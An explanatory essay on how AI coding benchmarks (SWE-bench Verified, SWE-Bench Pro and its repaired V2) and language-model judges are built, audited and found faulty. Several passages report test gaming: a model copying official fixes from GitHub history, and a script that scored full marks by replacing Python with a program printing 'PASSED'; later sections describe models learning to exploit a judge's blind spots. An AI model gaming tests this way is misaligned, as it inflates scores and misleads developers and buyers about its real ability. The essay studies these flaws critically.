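When a model's answer to a sum is scored by exact match, the score is rarely wrong, because anyone can check the addition. A claim that an ability appeared suddenly is easier to get wrong, but anyone who has the model's outputs can test it by rescoring them with a different rule. In 2023 outsiders couldn't do this for PaLM and several other models, because the developers kept the models private. Checking whether luck played a role requires training the same model many times, which is too expensive for the largest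 models.

Scoring a model's answers doesn't change them. Schaeffer and colleagues got both a sudden jump and a gradual improvement from the same GPT-3 outputs by changing the scoring rule. The rule can still affect later models because, as Wei notes, benchmarks act as an "optimization function" for researchers, who work to raise the numbers their field reports. If the usual arithmetic test had given partial credit for answering 37 when the correct answer was 38, developers might have had less reason to improve their models until they got the exact answer.

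## Automated tests as graders of AI-written code

Exact match works for a sum, which has one right answer, but a programming problem usually has many, and two correct programs may have no lines in common. Most graders of AI-written code therefore run it on test cases and pass it if every result is right. SWE-bench, the best-known grader of this kind, dates from 2023 and takes its tasks from real software faults. Researchers have since found that it can fail correct programs, pass wrong ones and give credit to a model that has already seen the answer.

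### How SWE-bench marks a patch

Many programmers share code on GitHub, a website where each project keeps its files in a repository. Users report faults in posts called issues. A programmer then proposes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and a maintainer, one of the people who run the project, decides whether to merge it into the official version. Programmers often submit tests with a patch. These are short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the output.

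The makers of SWE-bench collected merged patches and their tests from 12 projects in the programming language Python. One task comes from Django, a toolkit for building websites, whose check on usernames let through names that ended in an invisible line break. The human fix changed the ending of two search patterns. An AI model attempts the task as follows:

1. The model gets the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix. It sees neither the human patch nor the tests.
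2. It writes its own patch.
3. The grader applies that patch and runs the "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone. For the username fault, such a test could submit a name ending in a line break and check that Django refuses it.
4. The grader also runs the "pass-to-pass" tests, which worked before and should still work.

A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the score also depends on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files and run commands. A custom scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%.

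Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair because the issue was vague or a good patch could fail the tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

### A test that rejects a working fix

Some unfair tests remained after the review. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, includes a program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of other programs. In one issue, a user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes programmers add to indicate what kind of value is expected, such as text, and asked for the diagram to show them.

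The official fix put the new code in a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests that came with it import that function by name. Suppose a model adds the same feature to an existing function, and the diagrams come out as the user asked. When the grader opens the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an error before running any tests. The model gets no credit, even though the issue never mentions that name.

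OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the test in this case narrow. A wide test checks for something the issue doesn't describe. In a task from SymPy, an algebra library, the original patch fixed three faults and its tests cover all three, but the model is given a description of only one.

These tests worked well for their original purpose. The programmers who wrote them wanted to confirm a particular patch, and they already knew its function names and which faults it fixed. Problems arose when SWE-bench used the same tests to judge patches from other sources.

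### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI published its audit on 23 February 2026. It covered the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. Of the 138 tasks, 35.5% had narrow tests, 18.8% had wide tests and 5.1% had other faults.

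The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI examined, which were ones that o3 tended to fail. It comes to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. A model that solved every fair task and failed all 82 would score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading models may have had very little room left to show improvement.

The audit also found contamination, meaning that the models' training data had included some of the tasks or their solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash over as many as 15 turns to test what they had memorized. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed them. All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their official fixes. For the username fault, Gemini produced the new search pattern and the exact line numbers of the change when given only the task's identifier.

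Contamination also explains how a model can pass an unfair test. One Django task has tests that use a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it, and in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had introduced `edit_only` around version 4.1. A programmer who had never seen the official fix would probably have failed. On tasks like this, passing the strict test is fairly good evidence that the model remembers the fix, but the grader counts it as coding ability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that developers use SWE-Bench Pro.

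### SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) had introduced this harder benchmark five months earlier, with 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories. Its makers, at the data company Scale AI, tried to prevent both faults that OpenAI later described. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts added a list of requirements to each issue and, where necessary, the names that a patch should use. Much of the code came from private firms or from projects whose licences make companies reluctant to train on it.

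The best model at launch, GPT-5, solved 23.3% of the tasks. Eight months later the top score on the 731 public tasks was 80.3%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then reported an audit of those public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which resulted in 200 tasks being judged broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and retracted its recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates OpenAI's post to 8 July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which a task's instructions specified a single space but the hidden test checked for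 two.

"Broken" covers both tests that could fail a correct patch and tests so weak that an unfinished patch could pass. The engineers gave weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark. Excluding those leaves roughly a quarter of the tasks on which a model that followed its instructions might well fail, which suggests a ceiling of about 75% for a model that never guessed or remembered a hidden detail. Some models scored 80%, so they must have been guessing well, remembering, or getting the answers in some other way.

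Some models were looking up the answers. The Decoder reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June, because models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. After the firm replaced it with another benchmark, DeepSWE, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook one of its rivals. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied official solutions word for word from GitHub for 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

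Cheating probably doesn't explain most of the rise from 23.3% to 80.3%. The makers of V2, a repaired version of the public tasks, ran it with the internet cut off and the projects' history removed, so models could not have looked up the fixes. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks. The researchers could not rule out that models remembered fixes from their training.

### Repairing the instructions or the tests

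The two ways to deal with a test that checks an unstated detail are to state the detail in the instructions and to loosen the test.

When a task's instructions and tests disagreed, Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, always changed the instructions rather than the tests. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the repairs. One task asked models to list the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder's name when an application's name was unreadable. Models followed this instruction and reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test checked for "Sample", so the engineers added a line saying to remove the ending. For each such repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the official patch wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the repair went ahead only if that solution passed.

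They also found faults in the grading software. It could not run the hidden tests if a model had edited a file that the tests also changed, which caused 44 failed runs by Claude Opus 5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3. For one of these tasks, every correct patch had to edit such a file. The repaired grader passed unchanged patches that the old one had failed. The old grader also ran on the same virtual machine the model had been using, so a script got full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". V2's grader copies the patch to a clean machine before it runs the tests.

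The team argues that loosening a test changes what the benchmark measures, but adding to the instructions changes it too. Once the instructions include every detail, the benchmark measures how well a model follows a long specification, which few users write. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) criticises a SWE-Bench Pro task whose instructions run to about 6,000 characters and name some 39 pieces of code. The tasks in Senior SWE-Bench have short, natural instructions, and an AI agent writes tests to suit whatever solution a model submits. This removes most of the unfairness of a fixed test, but the test is no longer the same for every model.

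Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, tried loosening the tests. They had two language models read each task's instructions and tests, and flagged a task only if both models judged that some reasonable correct fix would fail. On tasks that humans had already sorted, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

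One flagged task was to make pylint store its data where a standard recommends instead of in its existing folder. The issue gave the recommended location, but the hidden test checks for a different one. None of the 30 leading submissions passed the original test, but all 30 patches passed once the researchers loosened it.

Across the flagged tasks, 61% of the 2,186 failed patches passed the looser tests. Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so the researchers also loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of failed patches passed those. Most of these came from five tasks, and in four of them the patches the researchers inspected were incomplete. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of failed patches in the flagged tasks that were correct. If that whole 61% were correct, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, and the two joint leaders would fall to third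 and fourth.

Stricter tests also change the rankings. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project whose additional tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed and changed the rank of all 30 submissions. But these tests are sometimes wrong. When researchers rechecked 90 patches for *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), they judged eight of the 60 that SWE-ABS had rejected to be correct and three of the 30 it had accepted to be wrong.

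The audits themselves disagree about how many tasks are faulty.

| Audit | Benchmark | Who looked, and at what | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain, 2025 | Verified | Two researchers, 40 unsolved tasks | 5–10% (extrapolated) |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Verified | Engineers, 138 hard tasks | at least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, 2026 | Verified | Two language models, all 500 tasks | 23% |
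| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | AI agents and a researcher, 286 flagged tasks | 27% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Pro | Engineers, the same 286 tasks | 34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu, 2026 | Pro | Two language models, all 731 tasks | 35% |
| Dan and colleagues, 2026 | Pro | AI agents and engineers, all 731 tasks | 66% |

These differences come partly from what each audit counted. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for overly strict tests, while Dan and colleagues counted every task they repaired or removed, and about half of those had faults in the grading software or its set-up. An audit is also a measurement, and its result depends on how it defines "faulty". Still, every audit that covered a whole benchmark found faults in more than a fifth of its tasks.

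### Asking the maintainers

A patch can pass every test and still be unacceptable to any maintainer because it is clumsy or ignores the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR reported how often this happens. Four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The patches covered 95 tasks, about a fifth of the benchmark, and came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the latest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5.

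The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes, giving the main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI model had written each patch. They couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks on such old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed a set of tests. METR also asked them not to object to a patch for lacking tests of its own, which made the review slightly easier for the models to pass.

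To find out how consistent maintainers are, METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. If a model with that raw rate passed the tests on 70% of the tasks, the adjustment would narrow the gap between its test pass rate and its acceptance rate from 36 percentage points to 20.

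On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They objected to some patches because of style, but to others because they broke other code or did not fix the fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also judged that more of its passing patches did not fix the fault.

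The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones, and for the same arbitrary reasons. That is reasonable, but a project's standards may also have risen since it merged the human patches, in which case some of the rejections were not arbitrary. The 68% is also uncertain, because it comes from only 47 patches. By the usual statistical formula, the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the adjusted score for a raw 34% between 43% and 63%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. The main finding doesn't depend on it, though, because even a baseline of 54% would leave a gap.

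The maintainers' disagreements over human patches seem to have been mostly about finishing touches. They rated about 85% of those patches at least 80% of the way to acceptable. When METR counted every patch that reached that mark as a success, the gap between the test results and the maintainers' judgments remained very similar.

Maintainers also accept patches that don't work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged patches that AI agents had written to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. A merge is therefore good evidence that a patch fits the project, but weaker evidence that it works as claimed.

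METR assumed that a patch that failed the tests would also have failed the review. It checked this with the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected a valid patch on only one task. Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that overly strict tests are far more common. The two findings may be compatible, since METR's models were mostly weaker, so more of their failures were probably real, and a maintainer applies stricter standards than a loosened test does. But if the tests do reject many good patches, METR's method wrongly counts those patches as failures and overstates the gap.

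METR cautioned that its study does not show that AI models are unable to write acceptable code, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer can revise a patch after review. Better instructions might remove many of the objections. METR also found that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but described this as weak evidence. When the researchers kept only the models that had been the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year and was no longer statistically significant. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, and nobody has repeated the study with the models that solve nearly all of SWE-Bench Pro V2.

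### What the score stands for

A SWE-bench score is the percentage of the benchmark's tasks on which a system's patch passed the tests. People generally take it as a measure of coding ability, which is much broader. Brand and Denain found that nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django and 87% are bug fixes. Engineers had estimated that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced programmer less than an hour. A high score is therefore good evidence that a system can make small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects, but little evidence that it can design new software or work out what a confused customer wants.

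Other benchmarks have the same weakness. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 22% did not define what they measured, and the reviewers considered nearly half of the remaining definitions contestable, which leaves roughly two in five with a widely agreed definition. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it should, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Agreement between two reviewers of the same paper was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The review excluded benchmarks that companies published without peer review, so its findings do not directly apply to SWE-bench Verified.

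*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) traces how benchmark scores reach the people who buy the models. Developers put the scores in launch announcements, and trade journalists repeated them as proof that a model was ready for business. A survey of 100 chief information officers found that external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around it, without knowing that some tasks had hidden requirements or that some solutions had been in the training data. OpenAI and Anthropic still report their scores, but have added footnotes about memorisation. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with its results, including what reviewers found and removed, the unstated details in its tests and a separate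 score for the cleanest tasks.

No audit can fully close the gap between passing tests and being correct, because tests cover only some of the possible inputs. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reduces the gap by adding machine-checked proofs. After a patch passes the tests, an AI adversary gets a formal statement of what the code should do and looks for an input on which the patch violates it. Someone still has to write the formal statement, and it could leave out something users wanted.

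### The three questions

When the tests change, the models' broad order stays fairly stable, but their scores and the top places change. The weakest systems on V2 are also among the weakest on its 51 hardest tasks. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra are level on the other 591 tasks, while Astra solves 46 of the hardest ones and Gemini solves 30. The models in METR's study do much worse by the maintainers' standard than on the tests.

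Tests can give a wrong verdict on a patch, and on a public benchmark anyone with enough time can show this by running the code. Checking a whole benchmark took teams of engineers and hundreds of hours, and Ganhotra notes that OpenAI's audits did not publish their verdicts on individual tasks. AI developers also report scores on private benchmarks, which nobody outside the company can check. It is harder to show that a maintainer was wrong to reject a patch for its style, because the maintainers decide the project's style.

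Running the tests doesn't change a patch, but the benchmark probably changes the models. Developers have good reasons to raise a score that appears in every launch, as Goodhart's law suggests, and many train models on similar tasks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audited 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym, a training collection, and judged that the tests in 1,091 of them reject some correct fixes. A model trained on those tasks gets no reward for a correct patch that differs from the original in a detail the tests check. Over many tasks, it may learn to guess what the original programmer wrote, which would raise its score on SWE-bench but help little with bugs nobody has fixed before.

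## Language models as judges of other models' answers

A grader can check a program by running it, but can't check an explanation, a summary or a legal opinion that way. To score many such answers, developers use a language model as the judge, which needs no hidden tests. Its standards come partly from a written prompt and partly from its training, and nobody can write out the learned standards as a list of rules.

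### From a prompt to an average

The marking of physics questions by Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, shows the usual procedure:

1. Software assembles a prompt containing the question, the answer to be marked, the number of marks available and, in some versions, a model solution.
2. The prompt also contains the marking rules. The judge must compare the answer with the solution, award a whole number of marks, add no criteria of its own and give credit for a different method if it is clearly correct.
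3. The judge returns only a number, in a format that software can read.
4. The software repeats this for every answer and averages the marks.

Many judges work from a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Others compare two answers and pick the better one. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes a simple version of this comparison, in which the judge gives its choice without explanation, and a longer one, in which the judge first writes its own answer and then analyses both candidates. A reward model, a related kind of grader, scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins.

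Using language models to judge other models' answers became popular in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, and Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared AI judges' verdicts with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of website users. The strongest judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. In a later test, described in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena with fixed answers from another version of GPT-4. The results matched the human votes better than those of other common automated tests.

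Developers now use AI judges to rank models and, as *FairJudge* (2026) notes, to supply the preferences that models train on. Safety testers use them to decide whether an answer is harmful.

### Agreement beyond chance

An agreement rate of 80% or more between a model judge and a human means little unless we know how often they would agree by chance. Suppose each rates the same 100 answers as good or bad, each calls 90 of them good, and they agree on 84. If their ratings were unrelated, they would still agree on about 82.

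| | Human: good | Human: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: good | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| Judge: bad | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

If the judge had chosen its 90 good answers at random, it would have included about 81 of the human's 90 good ones, and its 10 bad answers would have included one of the human's 10 bad ones. So luck alone would give 82 agreements. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the judge achieves:

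κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.11

This judge identified only two of the ten answers that the human rated bad. A program that called every answer good would agree with the human on 90 of the 100 answers, more often than the judge did, but its kappa would be 0, meaning its agreement was no better than chance.

Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad answers. If the judge and the human had each called 50 of the 100 answers good and still agreed on 84, chance would account for only 50 agreements and kappa would be 0.68. Kappas from different collections of answers are therefore hard to compare.

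A judge that picked between two answers at random would agree with the human half of the time, so agreement above 80% is well beyond luck. But a program can also beat chance without understanding the answers. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained simple programs to predict people's choices from surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. On MT-Bench, the programs picked the answer that people had preferred in 67.4% of pairs. The researchers could not tell whether better answers tend to look different or people were partly choosing by length. Either way, a judge that shared people's taste in formatting would get a good part of its agreement that way.

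Such clues are hard to remove. RewardBench, a test for reward models, limited the length of preferred answers to try to keep length from giving the answer away. In the published set, a program that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

### Steady verdicts that miss a change of meaning

Most research on AI judges has asked whether their verdicts stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the order of two answers. Chen and colleagues point out that a thermometer stuck at one reading would pass this test. A good judge must also change its verdict when something relevant changes.

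Researchers tested language models as judges of whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They used edited versions of claims. For example, if a claim says that a method may improve performance in one river basin, an edit could widen its scope to all basins, or raise its strength by saying that the method "substantially and consistently" improves performance. Other edits changed only the format, word order or formality. One model wrote the edits and a model from another family checked them. Three people then decided, without knowing which sentence was edited, whether the second sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. The researchers kept an edit only if at least two of the three people agreed that it had the intended effect, which left 246 edits that changed the meaning and 96 that did not.

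Seven judges graded the claims, each with a cut-off set so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, verdicts stayed the same on 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the meaning. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict on 56.1% of these meaning-altering edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, on 9.3%. Judges changed their verdicts on 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier, for example from "some" to "all", but on only 21% of the edits that removed a hedge such as "may".

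The seven judges were mostly small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. Requiring steadiness also reduces sensitivity somewhat, because a looser cut-off would have let more verdicts change. And a judge may have detected a difference that its grading scale was too coarse to show. Even with these caveats, the usual inference from steadiness to responsiveness fails because the two can vary independently. Making a judge immune to length and formatting does not show whether it responds to content.

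### Close to the average mark, in the wrong order

Yeadon and colleagues had five leading models mark short physics essays. Five experienced people had already marked all 55 scripts, each containing five essays, out of 100. Without guidance, the models marked harshly, and their combined mark was 13.42 marks away from the human average. General guidance on the course content barely helped. When the researchers showed the models five scripts with their human marks, ranging from weak to strong, the error fell to 3.16. Two human markers differed by 6.84 marks on average, so the models now seemed to mark better than people.

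The models still could not put the essays in the right order. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two markers order the essays identically, 0 when their orders are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, a marker who gives the same marks in reverse order has the right average and spread but a correlation of −1. The models' correlation with the average human mark was 0.088 without examples and 0.034 with them, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. The examples had shown the models where marks usually fall, but not how to recognise a better essay.

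The small error is also less impressive than it looks because the target marks were averages of five markers' scores. Such averages vary much less than one marker's scores, so almost all the targets lay in a narrow band. By a rough calculation from the study's figures, a program that gave every script 66 would have been out by two to three marks, a smaller error than the models made.

The human markers hardly agreed with one another either. Their average rank correlation was 0.054, so the study can't show that the models missed a real order of quality. There may have been no stable order, or the five markers may have been unable to find it with a loose marking scheme.

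The same models did well where an answer could be checked. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, their combined marks had a rank correlation of 0.849 with the human marks, and 0.885 when the models had the official solutions. GPT-3.5 had written all the answers, so real students' work might be harder to mark. The models also marked plots well, with correlations above 0.83. But their marks depended heavily on the solution they received. When the solutions contained deliberate errors, such as a flipped sign, the average marking error rose from 8.3% of the available marks to 31.6%. On five questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that deserved full marks, because it did not match the false solution.

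### One set of replays, three figures

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, tested whether the same judge gives the same verdict twice. They sent a judge 100 requests to rank ten candidates, waited at least 24 hours and sent exactly the same requests again. Every technical check passed, but some of the rankings changed.

| What counts as the same | Matches | Stability |
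|---|---|---|
| The whole ranking of ten | 78 of 100 | 78% |
| The top candidate | 95 of 100 | 95% |
| The order of each pair | 4,436 of 4,500 | 98.6% |

A ranking of ten answers contains 45 pairs. If two neighbours swap places, only one pair changes, but the whole ranking counts as different. Before the replay, the researchers had set a pass mark of 99% on the strictest measure, so the judge failed. They could have described the same judge as nearly perfect if they had chosen the measure afterwards. They had decided some other parts of this trial only after seeing early results. They recommend choosing the measure beforehand, according to what the conclusion needs. For example, someone who uses only the top answer doesn't need the order of the other nine.

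Zhu and Zhang found that when they repeated requests on the same day, the median rate of identical rankings was 80.5%, against 80.0% between days, so an overnight change in the model, which they had first suspected, wasn't the cause. The likely explanation is that providers process many users' requests together, which alters the rounding in the calculations just enough to reverse two candidates that are almost level. Four providers showed the same problem.

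An earlier version of their instrument had a more basic fault. The judge answered A or B, with one letter meaning "correct", and the ranking of the candidates tended to reverse when the researchers swapped the letters' meanings.

Some reliability figures depend more on the answers than on the judge. Louis Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard coefficient, which measures how consistently the checklist items separate strong answers from weak ones, was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for a perfect answer key. In simulations, the coefficient for a judge with the same error rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality.

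This matters for proposals to certify judges. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) sensibly tests whether a judge's scores hold when typing errors, line breaks and synonyms are added to its prompt. It also treats a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model is unfit to judge. Louis Zhu objects that reliability, too, depends on the spread of the answers. Comparing verdicts with known correct marks is more informative. Haiku gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from an answer but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so a pass mark set on its scores would let too many answers through.

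### Instruments that nobody designed

The maker of a mercury thermometer knows that the reading rises because mercury expands when it warms. The developers of a learned instrument have no such principle to work from. They adjust a model's parameters until its outputs on many examples match the desired ones, and many different settings may match equally well.

*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) describes two simple models that learned to estimate temperature from chemical sensors and humidity readings. Their errors on later data were similar and both passed the usual checks, so an engineer might have used either. Yet their estimates differed by an amount that changed with the temperature. Random errors would not do this, so the models were in effect using different rules for turning sensor readings into degrees. Žliobaitė concludes that examining one trained model cannot establish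 what a learned instrument measures, and that developers should train several under the same specification and see whether they agree.

The two models used partly different sensors, so they resemble the mercury and alcohol thermometers more than two copies of one design. They could also be checked against a real temperature. The argument should apply more strongly to AI judges, because the quality of an essay can't be checked this way.

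Essay marking provides direct evidence that judges disagree. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models mark 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English. On the Portuguese essays, the models' marks had similar correlations with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most generous models differed by 219 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Correlation doesn't measure this difference, because it stays the same if a marker takes 200 points off every essay.

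Marks also differed by up to 133 points between versions of the same model. A school that changed versions from one year to the next could record a sharp fall in the quality of its pupils' writing that never happened. The provider of one of the 12 models withdrew access during the study, so Sunkavalli couldn't repeat that model's marking.

If people mark 30 to 100 of the essays, their marks can be used to adjust the judge's scale and correct for harshness. In Sunkavalli's test, this almost completely removed a false decline of 133 points, but it did not remove disagreements about which essays were better. Averaging several marks from the same judge did not remove them either. It made the judge's scores steadier but no more accurate.

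### Inside the spread of human graders

Human graders disagree as well, and the best case for AI judges is that in some fields, such as law, they disagree no more than people do. In a German study, the highest and lowest grades for the same law exam script differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale of 0 to 18.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tests legal reasoning and compares its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, with three independent human reviews of each of 45 answers. The judge's scores correlated at 0.76 with the average human score. Agreement on whether an answer should pass had a kappa of 0.60, far better than in the worked example. The judge was off by an average of 10.8 points out of 100, while the highest and lowest human scores for an answer were typically 23.9 points apart.

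A stricter test checks whether a judge could replace one of the five reviewers. It compares the judge with each reviewer in turn, and the judge wins if it agrees with the other four about as well as that reviewer does, with some allowance for the judge being cheaper. A judge passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers. On answers written by people, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Opus 4.7 each won against three of the five, and the other four judges failed. With so few reviewers, the plausible range for GPT-5.4-mini's win rate is 15% to 95%, so this is encouraging but far from settled. On answers written by AI models, all six judges failed. This result matters more for a benchmark, because every answer on the leaderboard comes from an AI model.

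Matching the human spread is also a weak standard when people disagree a great deal. On the physics essays, the models' rank correlation with the human average was about as poor as the correlation between two people, and both were too low to be useful for ranking the essays. A panel's average is a much better standard. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of legal grading, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the whole group's average had a reliability of 0.96. Nagl concludes that the evidence supports using AI judges for practice feedback, for benchmarks and as assistants to examiners, but not as replacements for examiners when a grade counts.

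### From one verdict to a place on the leaderboard

The legal benchmark shows what happens to a verdict afterwards. Suppose a model writes a case solution several pages long.

The judge gives each answer ten scores, on criteria such as legal grounding, reasoning from the facts and terminology. Software adds these up to a total out of 100, so an answer with good reasoning and a wrong conclusion can get the same total as one with poor reasoning and a correct conclusion. The total becomes a grade from 0 to 18, and the answer passes if the total is at least 50. The pass rate counts both a 51 and a 95 as passes but a 49 as a failure, although the judge's average error is more than ten points.

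The next step is to average the scores over all the model's answers, which largely cancels out random errors but not a consistent bias. If the judge gives every polished answer three points too many, a model whose answers are all polished will average three points too high, however many answers it writes. The average also hides uneven performance, such as handling contracts well and criminal law badly.

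Finally, the researchers rank the models by averaging their results on three collections of questions, which contain 15 cases, 581 cases and 531 short questions. The collections count equally, so each of the 15 cases has almost 39 times the weight of one of the 581. In the published figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first with 71.1 points and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 70.4, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty on the 15 cases. If every question counted equally, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, an entry that combines two Google models, would drop from fifth to seventh. As with the law schools, someone who sees only the final position can't see these choices.

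The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also appears on the leaderboard it scores, in sixth place. Nagl and colleagues tested for favouritism by using five other models as judges. The rankings of the 12 systems were very similar, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. This is good evidence that the broad order doesn't depend on one judge's biases, though all six judges could share a bias.

### From a verdict to a training signal

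A judge's verdicts can also change how later models answer. In preference training, a model writes two answers to the same prompt, the judge picks one, and the training process adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more likely and the other less likely. Over many thousands of pairs, the model comes to write more of the kinds of answers the judge tends to pick.

Even a weak preference can have a large effect if the process repeats. Suppose a model writes in a confident style half the time, and the judge picks the confident answer in 55% of pairs that are otherwise equal. In an idealised version of this training, each round multiplies the odds of the confident style by the odds that the judge picks it:

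new odds = old odds × 0.55 / 0.45

One round raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 55%, and ten rounds raise it to about 88%. Real training includes other pressures and usually stops earlier, but it shifts answers in the same direction. The model gets better if the judge's preference reflects quality, but if the preference is only a habit of the judge, the model acquires that habit.

Chen and colleagues argue that the differences a judge fails to detect matter as much as its preferences, because a model in training can exploit them. If a judge's scores rarely change when a writer removes "may", training gives the model little incentive to keep the word. If people reading the answers also find certainty more persuasive, nothing in the training favors keeping it. This prediction is plausible, but they have not tested it on a model in training.

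Using similar judges for training and ranking makes the problem harder to detect. A model that has learned to suit one judge will get higher scores from it, and probably from others that score answers similarly, whether or not its answers have improved. For example, a grader that favors long answers would give rising scores to a model that had learned from its verdicts to write longer ones.

### The three questions

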